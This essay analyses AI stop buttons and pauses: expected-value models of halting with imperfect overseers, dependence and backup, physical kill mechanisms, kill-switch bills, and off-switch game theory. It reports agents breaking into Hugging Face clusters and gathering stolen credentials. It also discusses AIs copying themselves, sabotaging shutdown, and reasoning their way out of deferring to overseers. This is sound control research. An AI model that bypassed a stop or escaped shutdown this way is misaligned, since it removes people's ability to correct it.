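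Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that society may need "the option to buy time" but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

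Anthropic has acknowledged that any joint pause would need a way to show that everyone had really slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. It would include verification because the parties would not trust each other. A company can halt one misbehaving agent without such an agreement.

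If the overseer has learned nothing by the end of the pause, the loss is small as long as she then shuts the AI down. The useless investigation uses up 3 units, which lowers the value of the weak judge's button from 1.53 to 1.37. *AGI Ruin* may be right that catching a dangerous AI doesn't teach anyone how to build a safe one, but the overseer doesn't need that knowledge to decide whether to restart the AI she stopped. The people who want to build the next AI do need it, and if they never gain it, she will face the same decision again with a more capable system.

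The greater danger is that staff restart the AI without having learned anything. A company loses something every day the AI is paused, and nobody can see the harm the pause may be preventing, so the pressure to resume grows. If staff restart after every inconclusive investigation, the pause in the example is worth −3.5, which is worse than permanent shutdown but much better than ignoring the alarm. The pause is better than permanent shutdown only if staff restart after fewer than about three quarters of the inconclusive investigations. OpenAI's pause in early July was roughly like this, because staff restarted the tests once they had repaired the server.

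Ending a pause when the overseers have met a condition, instead of on a fixed date, removes the temptation to simply wait for it to expire. Paul Christiano has called for a general pause that lasts until alignment and security are in a much better state, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. But such a pause may last for years, and people who want to resume will argue that a weaker condition is good enough. For a single halted system, the condition can be much narrower, such as an explanation of the alarm that someone outside the team has checked.

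Companies also have to use the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that recent slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted companies to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

### How much time Anthropic's delay gained

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

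Anthropic put off one training run for six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks the forecasting model underestimates the delay slightly. On this estimate, every seventeen days of postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by about one day. Anthropic did not stop its research, so much of the progress towards the next model could continue.

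A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay gained even less. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which could matter more than the dates.

Waiting periods that apply to every new model may gain more time. Anthropic will try not using each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as law, Lifland's estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould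 and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress.

All these delays are far shorter than their advocates want. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China.

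The value of a delay depends on how the company uses the time as well as on how long it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can use its computing power to serve customers, improve its models or study safety. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements and begins once AI has fully automated software engineering. Safety research then halves the danger every 2.9 months if it gets all the computing power. At that rate, six weeks would reduce the danger by a little over a quarter, but meeting a limit of roughly 1% risk of catastrophe per month would take at least 17.2 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same protection would take twice as long.

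### Why halting a misbehaving system is different

Anthropic's six weeks and a six-week halt of a misbehaving system are hard to compare because they reduce different dangers. Gan distinguishes the danger of running a model, which builds up for as long as it runs, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. A pause in development removes the second danger while it lasts, but the models already running remain as dangerous as before. Delaying the next model would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

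If an overseer halts one of those running models for six weeks, and the stop works, that model does no further harm during that time. Other research can't erode this gain the way it eroded most of Anthropic's delay, so the estimate of 2 to 3 days is no reason to think a halt is worth so little. But the halt doesn't slow the rest of the field, and other copies or other companies' systems may go on doing the same thing.

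People can also learn different things from stopping a system after an alarm than from delaying training. After an alarm, investigators have a particular system to study and a record of what it did, and they have to decide whether to restart it. A company that delays training a model can only study earlier models and hope that the lessons carry over, because the new one doesn't exist yet. It also has no restart decision to help it judge when it has learned enough. Anthropic, for example, has to decide for itself whether its next model meets the higher standard it has set.

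## Whether the stop works and is safe to use

In the worked example so far, stopping the AI has lost only the benefit of what it was doing. But stopping an AI can also do damage, for instance if a hospital has come to depend on it to dispense drugs. A stop that does more harm than good fails Carey and Everitt's caution condition, which requires that stopping do no net harm. The stop may also miss some of the machines the AI is running on.

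### When stopping does harm

Suppose that each stop does D units of damage, whether or not the course was harmful. A justified stop then saves S − D, and a needless one loses C + D, so the button's value becomes

V = p h (S − D) − (1 − p) f (C + D)

The other numbers in this table are the same as before (p = 0.02, S = 500 and C = 30).

| Damage from each stop (D) | Weak judge | Flagrant signs only | Perfect judge |
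|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 0.97 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 9.8 |
| 50 | −1.22 | 0.82 | 9 |
| 300 | −14.97 | 0.08 | 4 |

The weak judge's button becomes worthless when each stop does about 28 units of damage. The limit is higher, about 326, for the overseer who acts only on flagrant signs, because most of her stops prevent harm. Above 500, stopping does more damage than it prevents, so even a perfect judge should not press the button. If people depend on an AI so heavily that stopping it would do this much damage, it is beyond their control, even if it would obey the order at once.

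### How people come to depend on an AI

A company can become dependent on an AI without anyone deciding that it should. It gives the AI a job that the staff still know how to do. Some of them leave, the rest lose practice, and the company stops maintaining the old software. Customers then connect their own systems to the AI. Each step saves money but makes a later stop more damaging.

People can lose skills quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

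When many organisations use the same model, a stop affects all of them at once. A hospital might borrow staff from its neighbour if its own AI failed, but not if the neighbour had lost the same AI. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

Customers usually can't prevent a stop or recover their losses from one. NEPIC, an industry body in north-east England, points out that most AI contracts let the provider suspend a service that has become unlawful, usually without liability. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, exclude liability for lost data and profits. Running the model in a British data centre doesn't help, because the provider can still cut it off. These terms make it easier for a company to stop a dangerous AI, but they also mean the company doesn't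 pay for most of the damage from a needless stop.

### Backups, partial stops and safe resting states

A backup can make a stop button worth having by reducing the damage a stop does. Suppose a stop does 100 units of damage without a backup and 10 with one. The backup raises the value of the weak judge's button from −3.97 to 0.98, a gain of almost 5 units. The gain for a perfect judge is only 1.8 units because she stops fewer courses, 2% compared with the weak judge's 5.5%. The worse overseers are at telling harmful courses from harmless ones, the more they should do to make stops harmless.

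When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers could still use its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had barred the company from distributing the two models to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable them for everyone. Willison (2026) still had access to Fable 5 at 9:01 pm Eastern time, after Anthropic had announced the order, and lost it at 9:59 pm.

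The government then lifted the stop in stages. After two weeks it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that the abilities this exposed already existed in other models. If Anthropic was right, the stop was a false alarm that lasted 19 days.

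The case shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model from all its customers within hours and bring it back later. But it was an easy test, because few people can have depended on such new models, and neither was trying to stay in service. An older model is a poor backup if the fault came from training that both models shared. If the backup is a team of people, they have to practise the work regularly or they will forget how to do it.

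Operators can also limit the damage by stopping only part of the system. They can slow the AI down, disable one of its abilities or suspend a single user. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. But a partial stop takes more understanding, because the overseer has to know which part is causing the trouble. If she doesn't, she should halt everything that might be involved and let experts reopen the safe parts. Planners can also decide beforehand how much to stop in response to each warning sign.

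The system also needs a safe resting state, a condition it can stay in for as long as necessary without causing harm. A train can stand still on the track, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck but melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling them.

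An AI that manages payments could stop after taking money from one account and before paying it into another. Programmers can prevent this the way banks' databases already do, by grouping the steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. A safe point to stop is harder to find for an AI that balances an electricity network from second to second. If that AI stops, something else has to take over at once, and the operators should check that it can before starting the AI.

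### What the button does to the machines

"Stopping an AI" can refer to several different physical actions.

| Action | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | Stops one running program | Other programs continue, and management software may restart the one that ended |
| Cut the power | Stops all computing on those machines | Backup power may take over, and other services on the machines stop too |
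| Cut the network | Prevents contact with the outside | The AI keeps running and can still damage whatever is on its side of the cut |
| Revoke credentials | Locks the AI out of accounts and services | It may hold other credentials, and some stay valid until they expire |
| Withhold a keep-alive signal | Stops every chip that needs the signal to run | Chips without the mechanism carry on |

None of these actions undoes what the AI has already started. If it has hired a contractor or scheduled a program on someone else's server, the work will go ahead after the AI is off.

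Operators can cover some of the gaps by combining actions. If they cut the network first, the AI can't reach new machines and its memory stays intact for investigators. They can then end the processes still running inside and cancel the credentials. Operators who cancel only the credentials they issued to an AI may leave it with stolen ones, like those OpenAI's agents collected in July 2026.

The methods work best on machines that the overseer controls. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. A worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible. Defenders can also isolate a system with existing security tools,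 but only if they know where it is running.

A trained model consists of files, so anyone who obtains them can run a copy on suitable computers. Someone could steal the files, a developer could publish them, or an AI could copy itself to a rented server. Halting nine copies out of ten may prevent much less than nine tenths of the harm, because the remaining one can make more copies. In the formula, stopping the copies an overseer knows about counts as a hit only if the others can't cause the harm anyway.

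Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a way to stop copies that nobody has found. Data-centre chips could be built to stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. Overseers could then stop the copies by withholding the message, without sending an order to each one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related design in 2024, according to Axios, in which chips would need a valid licence to run. It acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would have to be hardened against attack and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

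Even with worldwide agreement, chips already in use would lack the mechanism unless someone could add it later. A broken transmitter or a successful attack on it would also stop harmless systems everywhere, including those that run hospitals. Sending separate signals to separate groups of chips would limit the damage, but the overseers would then have to know which group the dangerous AI was using.

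Vermeer has also studied a more speculative response, in which "hunter/killer" AI agents track down and disrupt a rogue system. These agents might reach machines that the overseers don't control, but releasing them would add another set of powerful agents that someone might need to stop.

### Why an operator might not press the button

Vermeer says that even where a switch would be easy to build, the incentives are "just not aligned" to use it, because shutting a system down disrupts operations and hurts the company's competitive position. The company loses revenue immediately, while much of the harm from keeping the system running may fall on other people.

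In the worked example, an overseer who counts all the avoidable harm should stop a course when its chance of being harmful is above 5.7%. A company that loses the full 30 units from a needless stop but would suffer only a tenth of the harm, or 50 units, would stop a course only when that chance is above 30 / (50 + 30), or 37.5%. The chance of harm is 10.9% when the weak judge raises an alarm, so the company would ignore all of those alarms. It would still act on flagrant signs, when the chance is about 67%.

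A company might therefore install a good stop button and use it only when the danger was obvious to everyone. Fines and liability for harm to outsiders would make it willing to stop on weaker evidence of danger. Giving the decision to someone outside the company who doesn't lose money from a stop would have the same effect, although that person may notice the danger later than the company would.

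Nitzberg points out that the people in charge may have to decide before they have all the information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks a kill switch is hopeless unless companies decide in advance how to respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute default is a rule of this kind.

### Emergency stops in factories, markets and a reactor

Factories have long given stop buttons to people who don't understand the machines. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, a person needs to do very little to use one. A single action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to restart it separately.

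The standard allows two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the moving parts immediately, and the other keeps the power on to bring them to a controlled halt, then cuts it. Engineers choose the controlled version where a sudden loss of power would be dangerous. The choice is harder with an AI, because a controlled halt gives a misbehaving system more time to act. Simple, separate software should manage the halt so that it doesn't depend on the AI.

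ISO 13850 supports the idea that designers can do the difficult thinking in advance and leave the user a very simple decision. But under the standard, an emergency stop supplements guards and other protection and never replaces them. Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt. A factory machine is also much easier to stop than an AI, because it stays in one place, its dangers are mostly visible, and it has no copies in other countries.

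In 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had no ready way to halt its trading system when it malfunctioned. On 1 August, new trading software was running on seven of the firm's eight servers. A technician had failed to install it on the eighth, where customers' orders set off an old, defective program. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill just 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

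Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its staff tried to find and fix the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse by activating the old program on those servers too. People who don't know what is wrong can do more damage by trying to fix it than by switching everything off.

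A prompt halt would not have prevented all of Knight's losses, because the firm already owned unwanted shares that it had to sell. The comparison with AI is also limited, because Knight owned all the servers and the program wasn't hiding anything. The case supports having a crude stop for a simple fault on machines the operator controls, conditions that may hold in many AI accidents but not the worst ones.

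China's stock markets tried an automatic stop in January 2016. Trading paused for 15 minutes if the main index of large companies moved 5%, and ended for the day if it moved 7%. Prices fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time reaching the second limit within minutes of the restart. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

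The regulator blamed a "magnet effect". As prices approached a limit, investors hurried to sell before trading halted, which pushed prices closer to the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model how this can happen even when investors behave rationally. The two limits were also close together, and a 15-minute pause gave frightened investors little new information. American markets use wider limits, starting at a 7% fall. These limits halted trading four times in March 2020, and regulators kept the system.

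Anyone can read a share index, so the Chinese scheme needed no expert judgement, but the people it affected could see a halt coming and changed their behaviour. Similarly, AI companies that expected a government shutdown might rush to finish their projects or move copies of their systems abroad. However, a stock market consists of people reacting to one another's trades, so a halt can directly cause the selling it is meant to calm. Most AI systems don't work like that, and an overseer can keep the timing of a stop secret.

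At Chernobyl, pressing the shutdown button made the reactor more dangerous for a few seconds. Operators pressed it on 26 April 1986, at the end of a test, when nearly all the control rods were out of the core. The rods slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but each had a section of graphite attached below it. As the rods began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up. Power surged and destroyed the reactor within seconds.

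INSAG-7, a 1992 review of the accident by an international panel for the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that this effect may well have been decisive. Engineers had observed it in 1983 during tests at another plant, but people widely believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never arise, and nobody corrected the design in time.

In most conditions the same button would have shut the reactor down safely. Overseers of an AI should therefore test the stop under the conditions in which they expect to need it, such as a heavy workload or a partly failed network, because a test on a quiet day tells them much less. No known AI becomes more powerful when someone starts to turn it off, but a badly planned stop could still increase the danger. For example, if the monitoring software runs on the same machines as the AI, cutting the power would leave the overseers unable to monitor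 copies still running elsewhere.

Reactor engineers can calculate the effect of inserting a control rod because the physics stays the same. The effect of stopping an AI, however, depends on what other people use it for, which can change without the developer's knowledge. A stop that was harmless last year may not be harmless now, so overseers have to repeat the tests.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a working stop and a competent person to use it, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

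Article 14 also expects overseers to understand the system's relevant abilities and limitations and to be aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Nobody could fully understand a superhuman AI as Article 14 expects, though they might still be able to use the button. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses.

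The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users and shut the technology down. It would set no standard of competence for the person using the stop. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider partial measures, such as slowing a system or moving work to a backup, and the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

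The department could also order a stop itself once it determined that a serious incident had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The department would not always have to wait for a disaster, because the list also includes warning signs, most of them obvious, such as an AI that sabotages a shutdown order or hides its actions from a monitor.

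Several provisions would make a government stop work more like a pause. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and inspectors would check that it had carried out the order. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A company that defied the order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, which would give it a reason to stop even if it would rather not.

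The government might still act too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access to several clusters in under 13 hours. The bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

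Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and at the end of November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. By then Lieu will be part of the leadership of a Democratic House, which may improve the bill's chances there.

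In September 2026, the UK government rejected proposals from members of both houses of Parliament to add an AI kill switch to a cybersecurity bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel's version, published as ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*.

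Britain can't shut down servers in other countries, which is a reasonable objection to a switch for all AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that a switch held by one country would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor. The objection is weaker against a narrower power. A minister could still stop a dangerous system in a British data centre, though closing the whole data centre would also cut off every other service that relied on it. The American order against Fable 5 reached much further because the developer was in the United States.

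The government has proposed a different power that could have a similar effect in some cases. Its own amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let ministers order certain organisations, including providers of essential services, to disable or stop using a supplier's products if these posed a risk to national security. The amendment does not mention AI, but an AI service could be one of those products. Ministers could also require the organisation to appoint a "skilled person" to help it comply. The amendment would not require AI developers to build a stop into their systems.

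On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, the government had rejected a last-resort power to shut such systems down.

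## Whether an AI would leave the button to a poor judge

Even if overseers have a working stop button, the AI might disable or bypass it, and it could do so with good intentions. Eight out of nine times that the weak judge presses the button, she stops a harmless course of action, so an AI that wanted the best for everyone might decide to spare people her mistakes. Researchers have studied this choice mathematically for about ten years, and more recently they have tested what real models do when someone tries to shut them down.

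### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the choice as a game between a human and an AI. The AI wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It moves first, and is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative.

- If it acts without asking, the result is U.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
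- If it proposes the action and waits, she can let it go ahead, for a result of U, or switch it off, for a result of 0.

Suppose the human knows U and always makes the better choice. Waiting is then never worse for the AI than the alternatives. Say it believes the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the AI waits, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The AI therefore has an incentive of 4 units to leave the off switch alone.

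Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this incentive Δ and prove that it is never negative when the human is rational, and is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly for her. The AI doesn't need to value the switch itself, because it treats the human's decision as information about what she wants, and free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average.

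The result depends on the AI being unsure of U. If it were certain, the human could tell it nothing new, and even a small chance of her deciding wrongly would give it a reason not to wait.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think the toddler should not have a prominent off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its objective, which is to drive safely to school, and the toddler would struggle to understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly.

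They also worked out the AI's incentive to wait for a human who makes mistakes, assuming that the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The mean μ is the AI's best guess of what the action is worth, and σ² measures how unsure it is. π is the probability, given U, that the human lets the action go ahead. Its slope π′ measures how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better, so E[π′] measures how responsive she is to the facts on average. C is a correction, in which she overrules what the AI would have done by itself. If the AI expects the action to be good, a correction means switching it off.

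The benefit of asking her is the variance multiplied by her responsiveness, E[π′]. It is large when the AI is very unsure what the action is worth and her answer depends on the actual worth. If she answers at random, E[π′] is zero and the AI gains nothing by asking, however unsure it is. Responsiveness plays much the same part here as discernment, h − f, does in the value of the button.

The other half of the formula, |μ| × Pr(C), is what the AI would expect to lose if corrections came at random. It grows with the AI's confidence that the action is valuable and with the chance that the human will overrule it. In the car example, σ² is small because the car has little uncertainty about what to do, and a toddler might press the switch for any reason or none, so Δ is negative.

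To draw conclusions about particular humans, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a specific pattern of error, in which the human lets an action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a higher β means a more error-prone human. If β is 10, she allows an action worth −1 almost half the time, an action worth −10 about 27% of the time, and an action worth −50 less than 1% of the time. Her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This is the hope behind flagrant warning signs in mathematical form: someone who often misjudges small matters will still recognise a disaster.

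The assumption helps the case for a crude stop, but it may be false when the stakes are highest. The human in this model knows what the action is worth and makes mistakes only in choosing. The weak judge in the worked example misses 70% of harmful courses of action because she can't recognize them as harmful, and a superhuman AI's worst plans may be the hardest to recognize.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly where an AI stops waiting for a human with this pattern of error. It waits as long as

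|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ = 20 and β = 10, the limit is 20, so the AI waits unless it expects the action to bring more than 20 units of benefit or harm. If the human is five times as error-prone, the limit falls to 4. If instead the AI halves its uncertainty, σ falls to 10 and the limit falls to 5. An AI that learns more about what people want therefore becomes less willing to wait for them, even if their judgment has not worsened.

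Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to wait, but the AI then makes worse use of what it knows. The loss is greater when the AI has many actions to choose from, as a superhuman AI would.

The limit also applies only to an AI acting alone. Agrawal and colleagues show that two AIs might not wait when both are running, even if each would wait with the other switched off. This can't happen if the value of both acting is the sum of what each would achieve alone, but it sometimes can if their actions affect each other.

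### When the AI knows more than the human

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the action, but the argument that a stop button is worthless assumes she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They proved that if the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal policy under which the AI never waits for her decision, even if she reasons perfectly.

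That nearly proves the objection, but it holds only if the AI knows everything useful that the human knows, including what she wants. Even then, it shows only that no policy does better than never waiting, so waiting may sometimes do equally well.

When each side knows something the other doesn't, the best policy can be a mixture. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that suits one of the two versions, and only the AI can see which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

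| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks first, she can't tell from its question which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average result is 1.

Suppose the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code brings 3 or −1. She allows the newer code only on version 2.0, where it brings 5, and blocking it otherwise brings 0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 7/4, and no other policy does as well.

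The AI is partly bypassing her, but only where the most she can lose is 1 unit. She still decides about the newer code, which could crash her computer. An overseer with a crude stop could accept a similar arrangement, in which the AI acts freely on small matters and waits before anything dangerous. However, the overseer would be relying on the AI to identify the small matters correctly.

Telling the overseer more can improve the average result while leading the AI to give her fewer chances to say no. Garber and colleagues give a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the overseer can see only the first digit, the AI does best to ask every time, and the average result is 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI does best to run one kind of code without asking. The average result is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI still asked every time.

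If the AI can tell the person holding the stop button everything it has seen, at least one optimal policy always waits for that person's decision. But limited communication between them can make the AI wait less often than no communication would. A superhuman AI might have only limited communication with people who can't follow most of what it knows.

These models also assume that the human and the AI interact only once and that asking takes none of the human's time. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) drops both assumptions. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what a person wants by interacting with them.) Over many rounds, an AI that proposes a bad action and is told to switch off has a reason to stay on and propose a better one. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", removes that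 reason. If asking takes the human's time, the AI will also stop asking about actions it is fairly sure are good.

Freedman and Gleave point out that the disobedient agents in their examples mostly do nothing or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. Such disobedience might still avert an immediate disaster, which is most of what an overseer with a crude stop wants. One commenter on their post thinks human error is a smaller problem than they suggest, because an AI that knew exactly how the human tends to err could allow for it. The commenter sees a greater danger in an AI that is mistaken about her or her values.

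### When the AI's own estimates are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects to the proofs that an AI will defer because they rely on the AI's own model of the situation. People need a shutdown button for cases when other safeguards have failed, and that model may be one of the safeguards that failed.

In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 unit and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. The human knows which it is and advises the AI. But in one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the AI values the bad outcome at +54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human advises, and half the time this loses 50 units. Letting the human order a shutdown changes nothing, because the AI sees no reason to obey.

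If the programmers instead force the AI to shut down on her order, she can advise the safe action and stop the AI if it does anything else. The average result is then 0.9 units. But the benefit disappears if the faulty AI can take a route that gives her no chance to stop it.

Any error in what an AI thinks is good also affects how it judges an order to stop. This is true even of today's language models, which don't contain a formula in which one wrong sign could reverse their values.

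The worked example can show how large the disagreement might be. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any pattern of human error, with one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. In the notation used for the button, an AI that acts at once expects

(1 − p) C − p S

If it waits, the overseer wrongly stops a share f of harmless courses and rightly stops a share h of harmful ones, so it expects

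(1 − p)(1 − f) C − p (1 − h) S

The value of waiting minus the value of acting at once is p h S − (1 − p) f C, which is V, the value of the button. So an AI that shares its overseers' aims would rather wait than act at once exactly when, by its own estimates, the button is worth having.

Those estimates may differ from the designers'. The next table keeps S = 500 and C = 30 and changes only p, the probability that a course of action is harmful.

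| Estimate of p | Weak judge | Flagrant signs only |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the designers) | 1.53 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | −1.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | −1.48 | −0.02 |

Designers who put p at 2% think the weak judge's button is worth 1.53 units, while an AI that puts p at 0.1% thinks the button loses 1.35 units. The button's value changes sign when p is about 1%, so the two sides can reach opposite conclusions while disagreeing only about how often the AI is wrong. An AI with faulty values will probably put p very low, because its plans are good by its own standards, and so it will see little reason for the button when the overseers need it most.

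The AI has more reason to leave the button to an overseer who acts only on flagrant signs. She rarely stops anything harmless, so the AI would prefer to be without her button only if it put p below about 0.06%.

An AI that would rather carry on might still prefer to stop once someone asks it to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a shutdown request is evidence that something terrible may be about to happen, and that a sensible AI would take it into account. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when its owner says so.

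How much an order should change the AI's mind depends on who gives it. If the AI's initial estimate is 0.1%, an order from the weak judge should raise it to about 0.6%. Stopping is worthwhile only above 5.7%, so the AI would still want to carry on. An order from the overseer who waits for flagrant signs should raise the estimate to about 9%, which is high enough to justify stopping. A poor judge can therefore persuade a well-meaning AI to stop if she raises few false alarms.

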